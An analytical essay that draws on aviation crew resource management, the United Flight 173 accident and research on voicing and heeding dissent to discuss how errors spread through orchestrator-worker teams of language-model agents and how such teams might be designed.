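# Crew resource management and human dissent practices as models for agent team design

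## What do an aircraft crew and a team of AI agents have in common?

Crew resource management (CRM) is aviation training in communication, monitoring, leadership and decision making. Part of it teaches a first officer how to challenge a captain who is making a mistake. Intelligence services and armed forces meet the same need with official channels for disagreement, devil's advocates who argue against a proposal whatever they believe, and red teams that attack a plan or estimate from an opponent's or outsider's standpoint. All of these practices are meant to bring dissent, meaning a judgment or evidence that contradicts the leader or the majority, to someone who can act on it.

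Software developers now build similar teams out of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. One model divides up a task, instructs other models and combines their results. If the directing model makes a mistake at the start, the others may act on it, and often no model on the team is assigned to object. The human practices might help, but airlines developed them for two pilots who sit side by side, see the same instruments and have careers to protect, and language models differ from pilots in all three respects.

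### One task from start to finish

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools, such as a web search, and feeds the results back so that the model can choose its next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents as little more than models using tools in a loop. It also describes the orchestrator-worker system, in which a central model (the lead agent) splits up a task, gives the parts to other models (the worker agents) and combines their results. The lead agent chooses the subtasks for each request, instead of the developer setting them in advance. This makes the system flexible, but it also means that usually no person has read the instructions before the workers get them.

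Suppose a user asks what the closure of a car plant did to a town. The plant closed in 2021, but the lead agent assumes it closed in 2019, when the owner announced the closure. The lead agent splits the question into unemployment, house prices and local reaction, and writes an instruction for each worker agent. The first is "Find out how unemployment changed after the plant closed in 2019."

Each worker starts with a fresh context, the text a model has before it as it writes. This context holds only the worker's instruction and search results, so the worker doesn't see the user's question, the lead agent's reasoning or the other workers' instructions. One worker finds that unemployment jumped in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and reports a sharp rise after the 2019 closure. Another finds a dip in house prices and also reports it as following the 2019 closure. The worker on local reaction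 finds accounts of protests in 2019 and a photograph of the last car leaving the line in 2021. It summarises the protests but leaves out the photograph, because its instruction already gave 2019 as the closure date. The lead agent then writes a confident answer that gives the wrong year for the closure and attributes the pandemic's unemployment to it.

The lead agent received three reports that agreed on the date, but the workers had all taken it from the lead agent's instructions. Suppose the lead agent was 60% sure of 2019, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and an independent report giving that date would be three times as likely if the date were right as if it were wrong. Three independent reports would multiply the odds by 27, to about 40 to 1, or 98%. Workers that copy the date from their instructions will repeat it whether it is right or wrong, so their reports should leave the figure at 60%.

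Developers have good reason to separate the contexts, since long contexts cost more to process and can make a model's answers worse. In *Anthropic*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) draws on the builders' account of Anthropic's own research tool, in which subagents search in separate contexts and condense their findings for the lead agent. A fresh context can even help dissent. In course slides, teachers at UT Austin advise programmers to have a new instance of a model review code changes, because in the context that produced the change "agreement is the easy continuation". But a fresh context protects an agent only from what is left out of its instruction, and in the car-plant case the error was in the instruction.

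Real systems make the same kind of mistake. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked lead agents for the release years of books, including *The Calamity Club*. One lead agent mistook the book for a film and told its worker to find "the most notable film or short film" of that name. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a test of how well models write instructions for other agents, documents prompts that look clean but lack the background a worker would need to evaluate the work. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tests teams on office workflows, a lead agent asked a worker to check some code before creating the branch that the check required. The worker failed because the branch was missing, and the lead agent never sent the task again once the branch existed. A log of that run would record the lead agent's error as a worker's failure.

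### How far a mistake travels

The damage this does is harder to measure than the examples suggest. Stojanovska and colleagues used four models and four sets of factual questions to compare a single agent that searched the web itself with a lead agent that had to send every search to a worker. On facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends, both arrangements averaged 77% accuracy. On later facts, the single agent scored 75% and the delegating team 66%. This is consistent with lead agents filling gaps in their knowledge with assumptions and passing these on, and the researchers did find that much of what lead agents added to their instructions about recent facts was wrong. But they also found wasteful searching and information lost between agents, so false premises don't explain the whole nine-point difference.

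Two other studies planted errors on purpose. *OrchestraBench* (2026) put faults into the prompts of a Claude model working through a chain of arithmetic steps, each dependent on the one before, with 30 runs for each type of fault. When a tool broke, the model did the calculation itself and always recovered. When the instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right result in 30% of runs. It never recovered from false material in the context, conflicting results from other agents, or a step taken too early, and the error reached every later stage. Retrying did not help because the fault was still there. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) placed an error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many others adopted it. Its mathematical model treats each repetition as a further chance of adoption. In the simplest version, if an agent adopts the error after one exposure with probability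 p, it adopts it after k exposures with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With an invented p of 0.2, the probability is 20% after one exposure and 59% after four, as when a lead agent reads four reports that repeat its own assumption.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the broadest catalogue of failures in ordinary runs, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It sorts failures into 14 types and covers 1,642 traces (written records of what the agents said and did) from seven software frameworks. The frameworks failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Going ahead on a wrong assumption without asking for clarification made up 6.8% of the failures, and incorrect verification, in which a check passes a faulty result, made up 9.1%. Ignoring another agent's input made up 1.9%, and withholding information only 0.85%.

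I would not conclude from those last two figures that staying silent and not listening hardly matter in agent teams. An agent that never received the relevant fact cannot withhold it, and none of the 14 types covers a lead agent's error passing into its workers' instructions. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and a language model did most of the labelling. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the taxonomy to newer models and found that incorrect verification best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini-3-Flash, it appeared in 66% of the failures and 14% of the successes. Some of that gap is built in, because a wrong final answer has usually passed whatever check there was.

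Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a post on Google's research blog, reported that teams of agents working in parallel without communicating "amplified errors by 17.2x", while an orchestrator held the amplification to 4.4 times. The underlying research paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), has since grown to cover 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. Its later version defines the two figures much more narrowly, as estimates of the extra computational work caused by coordination failures. They do not directly measure how errors propagate or how often a team gets the answer wrong.

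Kim and colleagues measure error amplification by dividing a team's error rate by that of a single agent, and they put the ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates are 46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for non-communicating teams and 46.3% for orchestrator-worker teams, which give ratios of 1.18 and 1.01 for the two kinds of team. The orchestrator-worker teams therefore failed about as often, on average, as a single agent. After the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on performance (p = 0.658), though its link with performance was more negative on tasks that a single agent did better at (p = 0.022).

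The Google experiments also look at errors that pass from workers up to the orchestrator, which acts as the checkpoint that catches them. They do not isolate the orchestrator's own mistakes. The closest evidence comes from trials on a web-browsing benchmark that paired a stronger model with a weaker one. In all three model families, a weak lead agent with strong workers scored two to five percentage points higher than a strong lead agent with weak workers. These gaps are small for a benchmark of 100 tasks, but they are a reason not to assume that the lead agent's judgment always determines how well a team does.

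### Noticing, voicing, heeding

For a subordinate to correct a leader, the subordinate has to see the error, say so, and have the leader act on it. These steps are noticing, voicing and heeding, and each can happen only if the one before it has. The chance that a leader's error gets corrected is therefore a product:

P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(voiced, if noticed) × P(heeded, if voiced)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a first officer notices 80% of a captain's errors and mentions half of those, and the captain acts on half of what he hears. Then one error in five gets corrected (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20). If training gets the first officer to mention 90% of the errors noticed, the share corrected rises to 36%. If training also gets the captain to act on 90% of what he hears, it rises to about 65%. The weakest step limits the result. If the captain still acted on only half of what he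 heard, even a first officer who noticed and mentioned every error would get only half of them corrected.

The runs that Stojanovska and colleagues collected contain a failure at each step. The worker told to look for a film called *The Calamity Club* could not easily notice the error, because its instruction did not mention a book. Another worker, sent to the World Bank's website for growth figures, did not report that the page blocked automated visitors, so the lead agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. When a worker correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, the lead agent concluded "Subagent is wrong" because it remembered the year as 2022.

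Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, come closest to counting such cases. They had a Claude model read the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and trace each failure to its origin. The typical error entered about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

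This sample cannot establish a heeding rate of zero, because it contains only failures and the protocol picks out the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. A fault that a worker caught and the lead agent repaired would be unlikely to appear. The 72% figure is more useful because it shows that the information needed to notice the fault was available in most of these runs, which makes the later steps worth working on. Speaking up could not have prevented every failure, though. In 26 of 58 runs of one orchestrator-worker system in the same collection, a content filter shut down the orchestrator and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written.

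The product is a simplification because it allows only one challenge per error, while a first officer can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of being heeded, a second attempt would raise heeding from 0.5 to 0.75, but a captain who has dismissed one warning is probably more likely to dismiss the next. Similarly, extra workers that are copies of one model with the same instruction are likely to miss the same things. The product also ignores false alarms. If a worker objected to everything and the lead agent always gave way, the team would score perfectly on voicing and heeding but abandon sound plans along with bad ones.

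### What counts as evidence that a practice works

Researchers have judged such practices by four kinds of result. Attitudes are what people say on a questionnaire, such as that a junior pilot should speak up. Behaviour is what they do in a simulator or on a flight. Decision quality is whether the crew or committee chooses correctly, and accidents are the outcome people care about most. For agents, the counterparts would be a model's answer when asked whether it would contradict a lead agent, what it writes during a real run, whether the team's final answer is right, and the harm deployed systems cause.

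Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the next. Suppose noticing stays at 0.8 but the leader heeds only one challenge in ten. Raising voicing from 0.5 to 0.9 would count as a large improvement in a study of behaviour, but the share of errors corrected, which is the product of all three, would rise only from 4% to about 7%. This may be why Stojanovska and colleagues saw only limited gains when they tried to improve voicing by telling workers to report failed searches to the lead agent.

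Accidents are the hardest result to use in judging crew training because serious ones are very rare in airline flying. A trial would have to run for a very long time to detect a difference, and aircraft, warning systems and procedures would all change in the meantime. With agents, a researcher can run the same task a thousand times with a practice and a thousand times without it, so good evidence on decision quality is far easier to get than it was for cockpit crews. That evidence comes from benchmark questions with known answers, though, and greater accuracy on a task such as dating novels does not show that a team would prevent harm.

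## How does crew resource management teach a first officer to challenge a captain?

Several airline accidents led to crew resource management. The one that did most to start it was United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel while its crew worked on another problem. On the evening of 28 December 1978, the four-engined DC-8 was descending towards Portland, Oregon, with 189 people aboard. When the crew lowered the landing gear, they felt a thump, and only the nose wheel's green light came on. The captain broke off the approach and circled at 5,000 feet to find out whether the gear was safe. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, includes a transcript of the cockpit recording from the last half hour.

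### Who knew about the fuel

The aircraft had 13,334 pounds of fuel when it began to circle at about 17:12. With the gear and flaps down, it burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it could fly for roughly an hour. By 17:44 the crew had finished every check in the manual, and the captain had told the company that he would land at about 18:05, once the flight attendants had prepared the passengers, and that he was not going to hurry them.

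At 17:46 the first officer asked the flight engineer, who managed the aircraft's systems, how much fuel they had. The answer was five thousand pounds, enough for about 23 minutes. Two minutes later the first officer asked the captain the same question. The captain said "Five" and added that the fuel pump lights were starting to blink. At 17:50 the captain asked for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air and three or four thousand pounds of fuel left at landing. The first officer said "Fifteen minutes?" and the flight engineer objected: "Not enough. Fifteen minutes is gonna – really run us low on fuel here." He was right, because fifteen minutes would burn 3,300 pounds and leave about 1,700. But the engineer then entered 3,000 pounds on the landing card, and a minute later the captain told him to inform the company that they would land with about 4,000.

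The first officer asked again at 17:56 and was told that 4,000 pounds of fuel remained. At 18:02, with the airport about five nautical miles away, the flight engineer said "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." The captain replied "Okay" and went on to discuss what they should do if the landing gear folded on touchdown. A minute later he told the air traffic controller himself that they had 3,000 pounds. Meanwhile, the aircraft was flying away from the airport on a heading that the first officer had accepted from the controller and the captain had not questioned. At 18:06, when they were 17 miles out, the captain decided to land. At almost the same moment, the first officer said they were losing an engine. The captain asked "Why?" twice before the first officer answered "Fuel." The aircraft crashed in a Portland suburb at about 18:15, killing eight passengers, a flight attendant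 and the flight engineer.

All three men knew how many pounds of fuel were left, but on the recording nobody converts that into minutes of flying time. The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel and not responding to what his crew told him about it. It also found that the other two had failed either to grasp how critical the fuel was or to get their concern across to him. The investigators leaned towards the first explanation, reasoning that a crew that understood the danger would have mentioned how much time was left.

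That reasoning assumes that people in a cockpit say what they know, but the same report warns that a captain's stature can lead others to keep their opinions to themselves. The flight engineer's own words are better evidence. As the engines were failing, he remarked that the fuel "sure went to hell all of a sudden", which suggests he was surprised. The first officer's state of mind is less clear. A historical note in AVweb's *Close-Up*, which reprints the accident report, says he knew that the fuel was low and failed to express his concern convincingly. But when he asked four questions in ten minutes, he may have been worried or just making routine checks.

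United's operations manual, in a version dated six months before the crash, required all crew members, including the first officer and the flight engineer, to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practices. The rule did not specify when a long hold becomes such a departure, how to phrase the warning, or what to do when the captain says "Okay" and carries on.

### From the accident to a course

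The captain of Flight 173 had 27,638 flying hours, more than five times as many as the first officer, who had qualified on the DC-8 only that June. *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61*, a page of lessons from the accident by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), suggests that this gap may have made the rest of the crew less likely to question him. It also describes the strict chain of command that was then normal in airline cockpits. People who study crews use the term "authority gradient" for a difference in status that affects how freely a subordinate speaks. According to the note that AVweb reprints, some captains of the 1960s and 1970s treated their crews as underlings who should speak only when spoken to.

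After the accident, the NTSB asked the FAA to have airlines train their crews to manage the people and information in the cockpit. It recommended "participative management" training for captains and assertiveness training for everyone else, so that captains would listen to concerns and other crew members would raise them. NASA, whose psychologists had been studying cockpit communication for several years, held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United launched the first airline course in 1981. According to the FAA, other carriers soon followed. In 1990 the agency started a voluntary training programme that included CRM, and it later made the training compulsory.

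The earliest CRM courses dealt with the psychology of the individual pilot and used tests of personal style. Later courses turned to how a crew works as a group, then included flight attendants and other staff, which is why "cockpit resource management" became "crew resource management". In the 1990s airlines began to write the skills into their flying procedures. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm (1999), in *The evolution of Crew Resource Management training in commercial aviation*, traced these changes and proposed error management as the unifying idea. On this view every crew makes errors, and CRM teaches crews to avoid them, trap those that occur and limit the consequences of any that get through. *Culture, Error, and CRM* extends the scheme to threats from outside the cockpit. The focus on error management matters for dissent because a first officer can then correct a captain's mistake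 as the kind everyone makes, without accusing the captain of incompetence.

### What went unchallenged in 37 accidents

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including the Flight 173 crash in Portland. It includes every major NTSB investigation from that period in which a large US carrier was involved and the agency cited the crew's actions as a cause or contributing factor. The researchers identified 302 errors in the files. Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge, meaning that one crew member made an error and another did not catch it. Such failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. The NTSB had judged the uncaught error to be a cause of the accident in 53 of the 70 cases and a contributing factor in another 12.

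First officers made 54 of the 70 failures, partly because the pilot who isn't flying does the monitoring, and the captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents. Captains fly only about half the time on ordinary flights, because pilots usually take turns. Captains may have taken over when conditions were difficult, but they were also flying in 13 of the 15 accidents that the researchers thought least affected by this bias. The NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from the pattern. The pattern would fit the idea that a captain's errors are harder to correct than a first officer's, but the sample includes only accidents, so it leaves out the flights on which a first officer spoke up and the captain listened.

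Another limit of the study, which the NTSB acknowledged, is that investigators could not tell whether a crew member had missed an error or had seen it and kept quiet. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the FAA, explains that a lapse of attention or understanding rarely leaves a trace in the wreckage. The count of 70 failures therefore combines failures to notice with failures to speak up, and it can't show which of the two a training course should work on.

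At least 28 of the 51 tactical decision errors went unchallenged, compared with 11 of the 73 procedural errors, such as a skipped checklist. A tactical decision error is typically a failure to change plan when the situation calls for it, and 20 of those 28 were omissions. The most common example was a captain who continued an approach that he should have abandoned. The NTSB suggests that a first officer would find this hard to challenge because questioning a decision may look like questioning the captain's authority, whereas a switch in the wrong position is clearly wrong. An omission also doesn't signal when to speak, so the first officer can keep hoping that the captain is about to act.

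Because of these findings, the agency urged the FAA to make full CRM training mandatory. The FAA's guidance already set out three parts of this training: classroom teaching, simulator practice with video of the crew's performance, and reinforcement by instructors and managers during everyday flying.

### Watching and calling out

Early CRM courses were better at teaching pilots to challenge than to monitor. Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes (2002), in *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety*, noted that many courses gave pilots little or no guidance on how to monitor. Airlines' lists of the second pilot's duties included the radio, the flaps and the flight log, but usually left out monitoring. A first officer who delayed data entry to watch the captain taxi might be blamed for the delay and get no credit for monitoring.

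US Airways, where two of the three authors were captains, renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring" and rewrote its procedures around that job. Pilots were to brief the approach before descending so that both would be free to monitor the descent. Only one at a time was to program the flight computer, and a pilot who had to look away for long was to tell the other that he was "out of the loop". Instructors also planted small faults in simulator sessions, such as an autopilot that failed to level off at the right altitude. Students tended to miss the first fault, but by the third session they usually understood what they had to watch for. When Sumwalt and colleagues published the programme, they did not yet have figures comparing monitoring before and after it.

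Pilots do part of this monitoring aloud through required callouts, which are phrases the monitoring pilot must say at a fixed point or when a reading passes a set limit. The pilot says something like "One thousand to go" a thousand feet before the assigned altitude, and "Sink rate" if the aircraft is descending too fast. Callouts help pilots notice problems because they have to look at the instrument to make the call, and a missed call is an early sign that monitoring has lapsed. Callouts also make it easier to speak up. The procedure sets when to speak and what to say, so a pilot can say "Sink rate" without expressing an opinion of the captain. But pilots can still miss callouts, and the NTSB lists missed callouts among the most common procedural errors in the 37 accidents it studied.

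### Why first officers hint

Most challenges have no script, and pilots then choose their words according to rank. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 157 pilots from three US airlines short descriptions of flights on which the other pilot was making a mistake, and asked them to write down exactly what they would say. In one, the aircraft was heading for a storm that showed on the weather radar. The table lists the researchers' sample wordings for that case, from most to least direct, beside equivalents for Flight 173. The Flight 173 hint is what the flight engineer said, and the other equivalents are invented.

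| Type of request | Storm ahead, from Fischer and Orasanu | Fuel running low |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Turn towards the airport." |
| Crew obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "I think we need to start the approach now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's head in." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "When would you like to start the approach?" |
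| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think it would be wise to go in." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." |

Captains mostly wrote commands, while first officers mostly wrote hints. Both became more direct when the danger was greater. Crew obligation statements rose from 4% of first officers' requests to 16% in high-risk cases, but hints remained their most common choice. In those cases, first officers were less direct about errors that would badly embarrass the captain than about less embarrassing ones. Women showed the same difference between ranks as men, and European pilots showed a weaker one. In one group of European first officers, commands became the main strategy when the danger was high, so hinting is not inevitable for first officers.

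A hint leaves the captain to work out both what is wrong and what to do about it. On Flight 173, "about three on the fuel" could mean that the plane had to land at once or just be another number for the landing card. The captain's reply suggests he took it as a number for the card.

In the researchers' last experiment, 63 pilots rated how well each type of request would work on them. Captains rated commands from a first officer below crew obligation statements, preferences and even hints. Pilots of both ranks gave higher ratings to requests that came with a reason, and thought them no less direct. These results suggest that a first officer should say what "we" need to do and why, rather than simply give orders.

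The high ratings for hints may overstate how well hints work in flight. The pilots had just read a description of the problem, so they knew what each hint referred to, but a captain absorbed in a landing-gear fault may not. Fischer and Orasanu also defined an effective request as one that suits the problem and maintains a good crew atmosphere, so their ratings partly measure politeness. The ratings cannot show which wording would have got the captain of Flight 173 to turn round.

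### From a question to taking control

With graded assertiveness, a first officer starts politely and becomes more forceful each time the captain's answer doesn't deal with the problem. Courses teach it as four steps, often under the initials PACE: probe, alert, challenge, emergency action. On Flight 173, at 17:50, the first officer might have started with a probe, a question that invites the captain to see the problem for himself: "How long will five thousand pounds last us?" If the captain answered "Five's about right" and went back to the landing gear, the alert would state the danger: "Captain, that's about twenty minutes. Fifteen more would leave us under two thousand pounds." The challenge would name the action and give the reason: "We need to start the approach now, or the engines will stop before we reach the runway." If that failed too, the emergency action would be to take the controls,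 turn towards the airport and tell the controller that the flight must land.

These steps mainly help the first officer voice a concern. The opening question is easy to ask, and he has been trained to go further after that, so he doesn't have to find the nerve to decide each time. The steps also help the captain heed the concern, since each one is harder to misunderstand than the last. On the recording, the first officer and the flight engineer use only probes and mild alerts until an engine fails. The NTSB counts the first officer's plea to get the aircraft on the ground, at 18:08, as his first direct statement. But the steps don't help someone who hasn't grasped the danger, and if the flight engineer really believed there was fuel to spare, he had no reason to escalate.

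Under the two-challenge rule, if the pilot flying strays outside a safe limit and does not respond properly to two challenges, the other pilot takes control. For instance, if the captain descends below the minimum altitude for an approach, the first officer would say "Altitude, we're below minimums", then "Captain, below minimums, climb now", and then take over with "I have control". Airlines adopted such rules partly because a pilot who has fainted or frozen may still be sitting upright with his hands on the controls. The first officer doesn't have to judge whether the captain is ill, stubborn or distracted before taking over.

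The rule lets the first officer correct an error even when the captain doesn't heed the warning. In the previous section's invented example, the captain acted on only half of the warnings he heard, and 20% of his errors were corrected. If every first officer who spoke up followed the rule through to the end, that share would double to 40%. It could not rise further, because the rule doesn't help with errors that the first officer misses or never mentions.

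A rule triggered by the captain's silence would not have helped on Flight 173, because he answered almost everything. A stricter rule that counts only a correction or a good reason as a response might have helped, but it needs a limit that everyone recognises. A minimum altitude is printed on the chart, but nobody had decided how little fuel was too little. The NTSB criticised the crew for not setting a deadline for starting the approach.

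### The right to stop a landing

At many airlines, a landing continues only if both pilots agree. Either pilot may call a go-around, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and trying again. If the first officer says "Go around", the pilot flying does it, and they leave any discussion until the aircraft is safely climbing.

Airlines can give a junior pilot this power because a mistaken call usually does little harm. An unnecessary go-around uses some fuel and takes several minutes, whereas a bad landing can destroy the aircraft. With this power, the first officer doesn't depend on the captain heeding a warning in the situation where the NTSB most often found captains pressing on. It counted 16 failures to go around in 10 accidents. Half of them involved an unstabilised approach, meaning the aircraft's speed, rate of descent or set-up was outside the airline's limits. Many airlines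 check those limits at a fixed height, such as 500 feet. The check gives the first officer a definite moment to say "Five hundred, not stable, go around", which a captain's failure to act wouldn't otherwise provide.

The right to call a stop is less useful when stopping is dangerous. By the time Flight 173 turned for the runway, it had too little fuel to climb away and try again. The NTSB thought that a properly planned hold would have left enough fuel for a second attempt.

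### The captain's part

All of these devices rely on the subordinate to act. The captain can help by inviting correction in the briefing before a flight. He might say: "If I do something you don't expect, tell me straight away. If I don't answer, tell me again, and if you want to go around, call it and we'll go." This makes it easier for the first officer to voice a concern later, because the captain has asked for it. It also helps the captain heed the warning, since he will find it awkward to ignore after promising to listen.

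A captain's invitation to speak up matters most when the crew are strangers, as airline crews often are. In the NTSB study, 11 of the 15 accidents with available data happened on the captain and first officer's first day flying together. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that position. A new first officer can't know how a captain takes criticism unless the captain tells them.

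A briefing can also assign someone to watch for a problem. Apparently nobody on Flight 173 was specifically assigned to watch the fuel, and the NTSB argued that a crew must divide its duties while dealing with a fault. When the captain began to circle, he could have told the flight engineer, "At five thousand pounds we go in, whether the cabin is ready or not. Call it out, whatever I'm doing." The call would have come at about 17:49, with 23 minutes of fuel left and the airport 13 miles away.

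## Did crew resource management change behaviour and prevent accidents?

Crew resource management changes how trained crews behave, but researchers have not been able to show that it prevented airline accidents. US airlines eventually had to train every pilot, which left no untrained crews for comparison. Hospitals later adopted the training at different times, so researchers could compare them, but the results were mixed. Most of these comparisons also tested a whole course at once, so researchers can learn little from them about whether teaching juniors to challenge leaders helps.

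### What trainees learn and do

Trainees generally like CRM courses, but how much they learn or change their behaviour is less certain. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) reviewed 28 published accounts of CRM training in aviation, medicine, offshore oil, shipping and nuclear power, and found mixed results for learning and behaviour. It could not determine whether the training had improved safety, and a similar review in 2001 had reached the same conclusion.

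*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 evaluations and got a more favourable result. Trainees rated the courses 4 out of 5 on average, and the training had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The researchers also asked for more rigorous reporting, so that others could calculate effect sizes from published studies. A pooled estimate can only include studies that report enough data, and those studies may not be typical.

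*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) pooled 20 studies from acute hospital care and found effect sizes (d) of 1.05 for knowledge, 0.22 for attitudes and 1.25 for behaviour. An effect size d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person scores higher than about 89% of untrained people on behaviour, but only about 59% on attitudes.

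The two analyses disagree about attitudes, but both found a large effect on behaviour. "Behaviour" here means teamwork in general, such as sharing out tasks and confirming instructions, so a crew could improve greatly on this measure without its junior members becoming more willing to contradict the leader. O'Dea and colleagues also found too little evidence to support an effect on patients or a long-term effect.

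### Why accident counts cannot settle the question

The FAA barred airlines from using pilots who had not completed CRM training by March 1998, so no untrained group remained for comparison. Comparing accident rates from before and after CRM does not isolate the training's effect, because aircraft and procedures were changing too.

Pilots trained in CRM had not all received the same training. In *Human Factors* (1997), GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, criticised the FAA's guidance for traditional training programmes. The guidance suggested topics but did not explain how to build them into a course, and it gave inspectors no standard for judging the result. An airline could teach CRM in a classroom and then run simulator sessions that covered only flying skills.

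GAO also reviewed 169 accidents at the ten largest US airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and GAO judged that the crew had not applied CRM correctly in about 15 accidents. It found such lapses in half of the serious accidents in which someone died. One was the 1994 crash at Charlotte, North Carolina, which killed 37 people. The captain, who was not flying and could not see the ground, ordered "down, push it down" as the aircraft met a sudden change of wind. The first officer obeyed without question.

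These cases show that such failures continued for more than a decade after the first courses. They can't show how many accidents CRM prevented, because GAO counted only accidents that happened. On GAO's reading, perfect use of CRM would have prevented at most about 15 of the 169 accidents, although these included some of the deadliest.

### What 172 cockpit recordings contain

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examines what crews said before they crashed, using 172 published transcripts of accidents between 1962 and 2018. The accidents involved airlines from 42 countries and killed 11,001 people, roughly 15% of all deaths in commercial and corporate flying over that period.

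Research assistants coded 14,128 conversational turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers. A turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks. The assistants marked each turn that raised a danger or expressed concern, which the researchers call safety voice. They then scored the response in the next three turns, which the researchers call safety listening. Immediate action scored 2, verbal agreement 1, no response 0 and disagreement −1.

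Someone in the crew voiced a concern in all but two of the accidents, one of which was Air India Flight 182, which a bomb destroyed in flight. On average, about 14% of a crew's speaking turns raised a concern. In 82 accidents every response to a concern was favourable, while in 33 the crew repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns. Noort and colleagues conclude that investigators cannot assume that silence caused an accident, and that speaking up is not enough to prevent one.

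Their finding that nearly every crew spoke up is weaker than it sounds, because it counts captains' remarks as well as their juniors', and remarks that came too late. One of the researchers' own examples is United Flight 173, where the first officer said "We can't make anything" as the engines were failing, and the captain gave the order to declare an emergency. They coded the remark as a voiced concern and the order as immediate action. They therefore recorded a concern as voiced and heeded in an accident known for the crew's failure to get through to the captain.

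The scoring of responses is also generous. On a US Air Force flight, the co-pilot said "lot of birds here" and the captain agreed, "Lotta birds here". The crew did not react in time, and 24 people died. The captain of Flight 173 answered "Okay" when his flight engineer told him how little fuel was left, which would presumably count as agreement.

Other transcripts show more clearly that crew members failed to heed warnings. In 1993, the flight engineer on Kalitta Flight 808, a cargo jet, warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew were looking for a light near the runway. The jet then stalled and crashed. On Aeroflot Flight 9981, the co-pilot asked to abandon a dangerous landing, and the captain replied, "Why are we going around?" He eventually agreed, but too late. A rule that the crew must go around first and discuss it afterwards is meant to prevent this delay.

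### Did crews change after 1981?

Noort and colleagues found that concerns made up a smaller share of the conversation in later accidents, although they had expected crews to voice more concerns after CRM arrived, which they dated to 1981. The year of the accident explained about a quarter of the variation. The researchers also report that responses became more favourable, and they suggest that a first officer whose captain listens has less need to repeat a warning.

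Longer cockpit recordings may explain at least part of the decline in voiced concerns. Older recorders kept the last 30 minutes of sound, whereas those introduced from the early 2000s keep two hours. A longer recording can contain more routine talk, which lowers the share of turns that raise a concern even if the crew raises the same number.

The improvement in listening is also less certain than the paper's summary implies. Comparing listening before and after 1981, the researchers report an F statistic (the variation between groups relative to the variation within them) of 1.685, with 1 and 133 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.001. With those degrees of freedom, chance alone would produce an F statistic at least that large about one time in five, so at least one of the printed numbers must be wrong. The researchers have released their data, so a reanalysis could show whether listening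 improved.

Both trends depended on power distance, the extent to which people in a society accept unequal authority as normal. The researchers gave each crew the score on Geert Hofstede's power distance index for the country where its airline was registered. Voiced concerns fell most steeply, and responses improved, where power distance was low. Across the whole period, juniors spoke up less in countries with high power distance and captains spoke up more. The odds that a junior's remark raised a concern fell by about a third for every 50-point increase on the index. Noort and colleagues conclude that CRM needs tailoring to places where deference to seniors is stronger.

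That conclusion depends on the date used to separate accidents before CRM from those after it. Large American carriers adopted CRM in about 1981, but smaller operators and airlines in many other countries did so later. If airlines in countries with high power distance started late, many of the accidents counted as "after CRM" involved crews that had never taken a course. Late adoption could then look like resistance to the training. A study that used each airline's own adoption date could distinguish the two.

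Juniors spoke up less often in countries with high power distance, but captains there did not respond measurably worse when they did, which does not fit the usual account of deference. If this result holds up, training in those countries has more to gain from getting first officers to voice concerns than from teaching captains to accept them.

### Why a sample of accidents misleads

The recordings, like the NTSB's study of 37 accidents, leave out every flight on which a warning prevented an accident. Noort and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that airlines closely guard data on normal flights and close calls.

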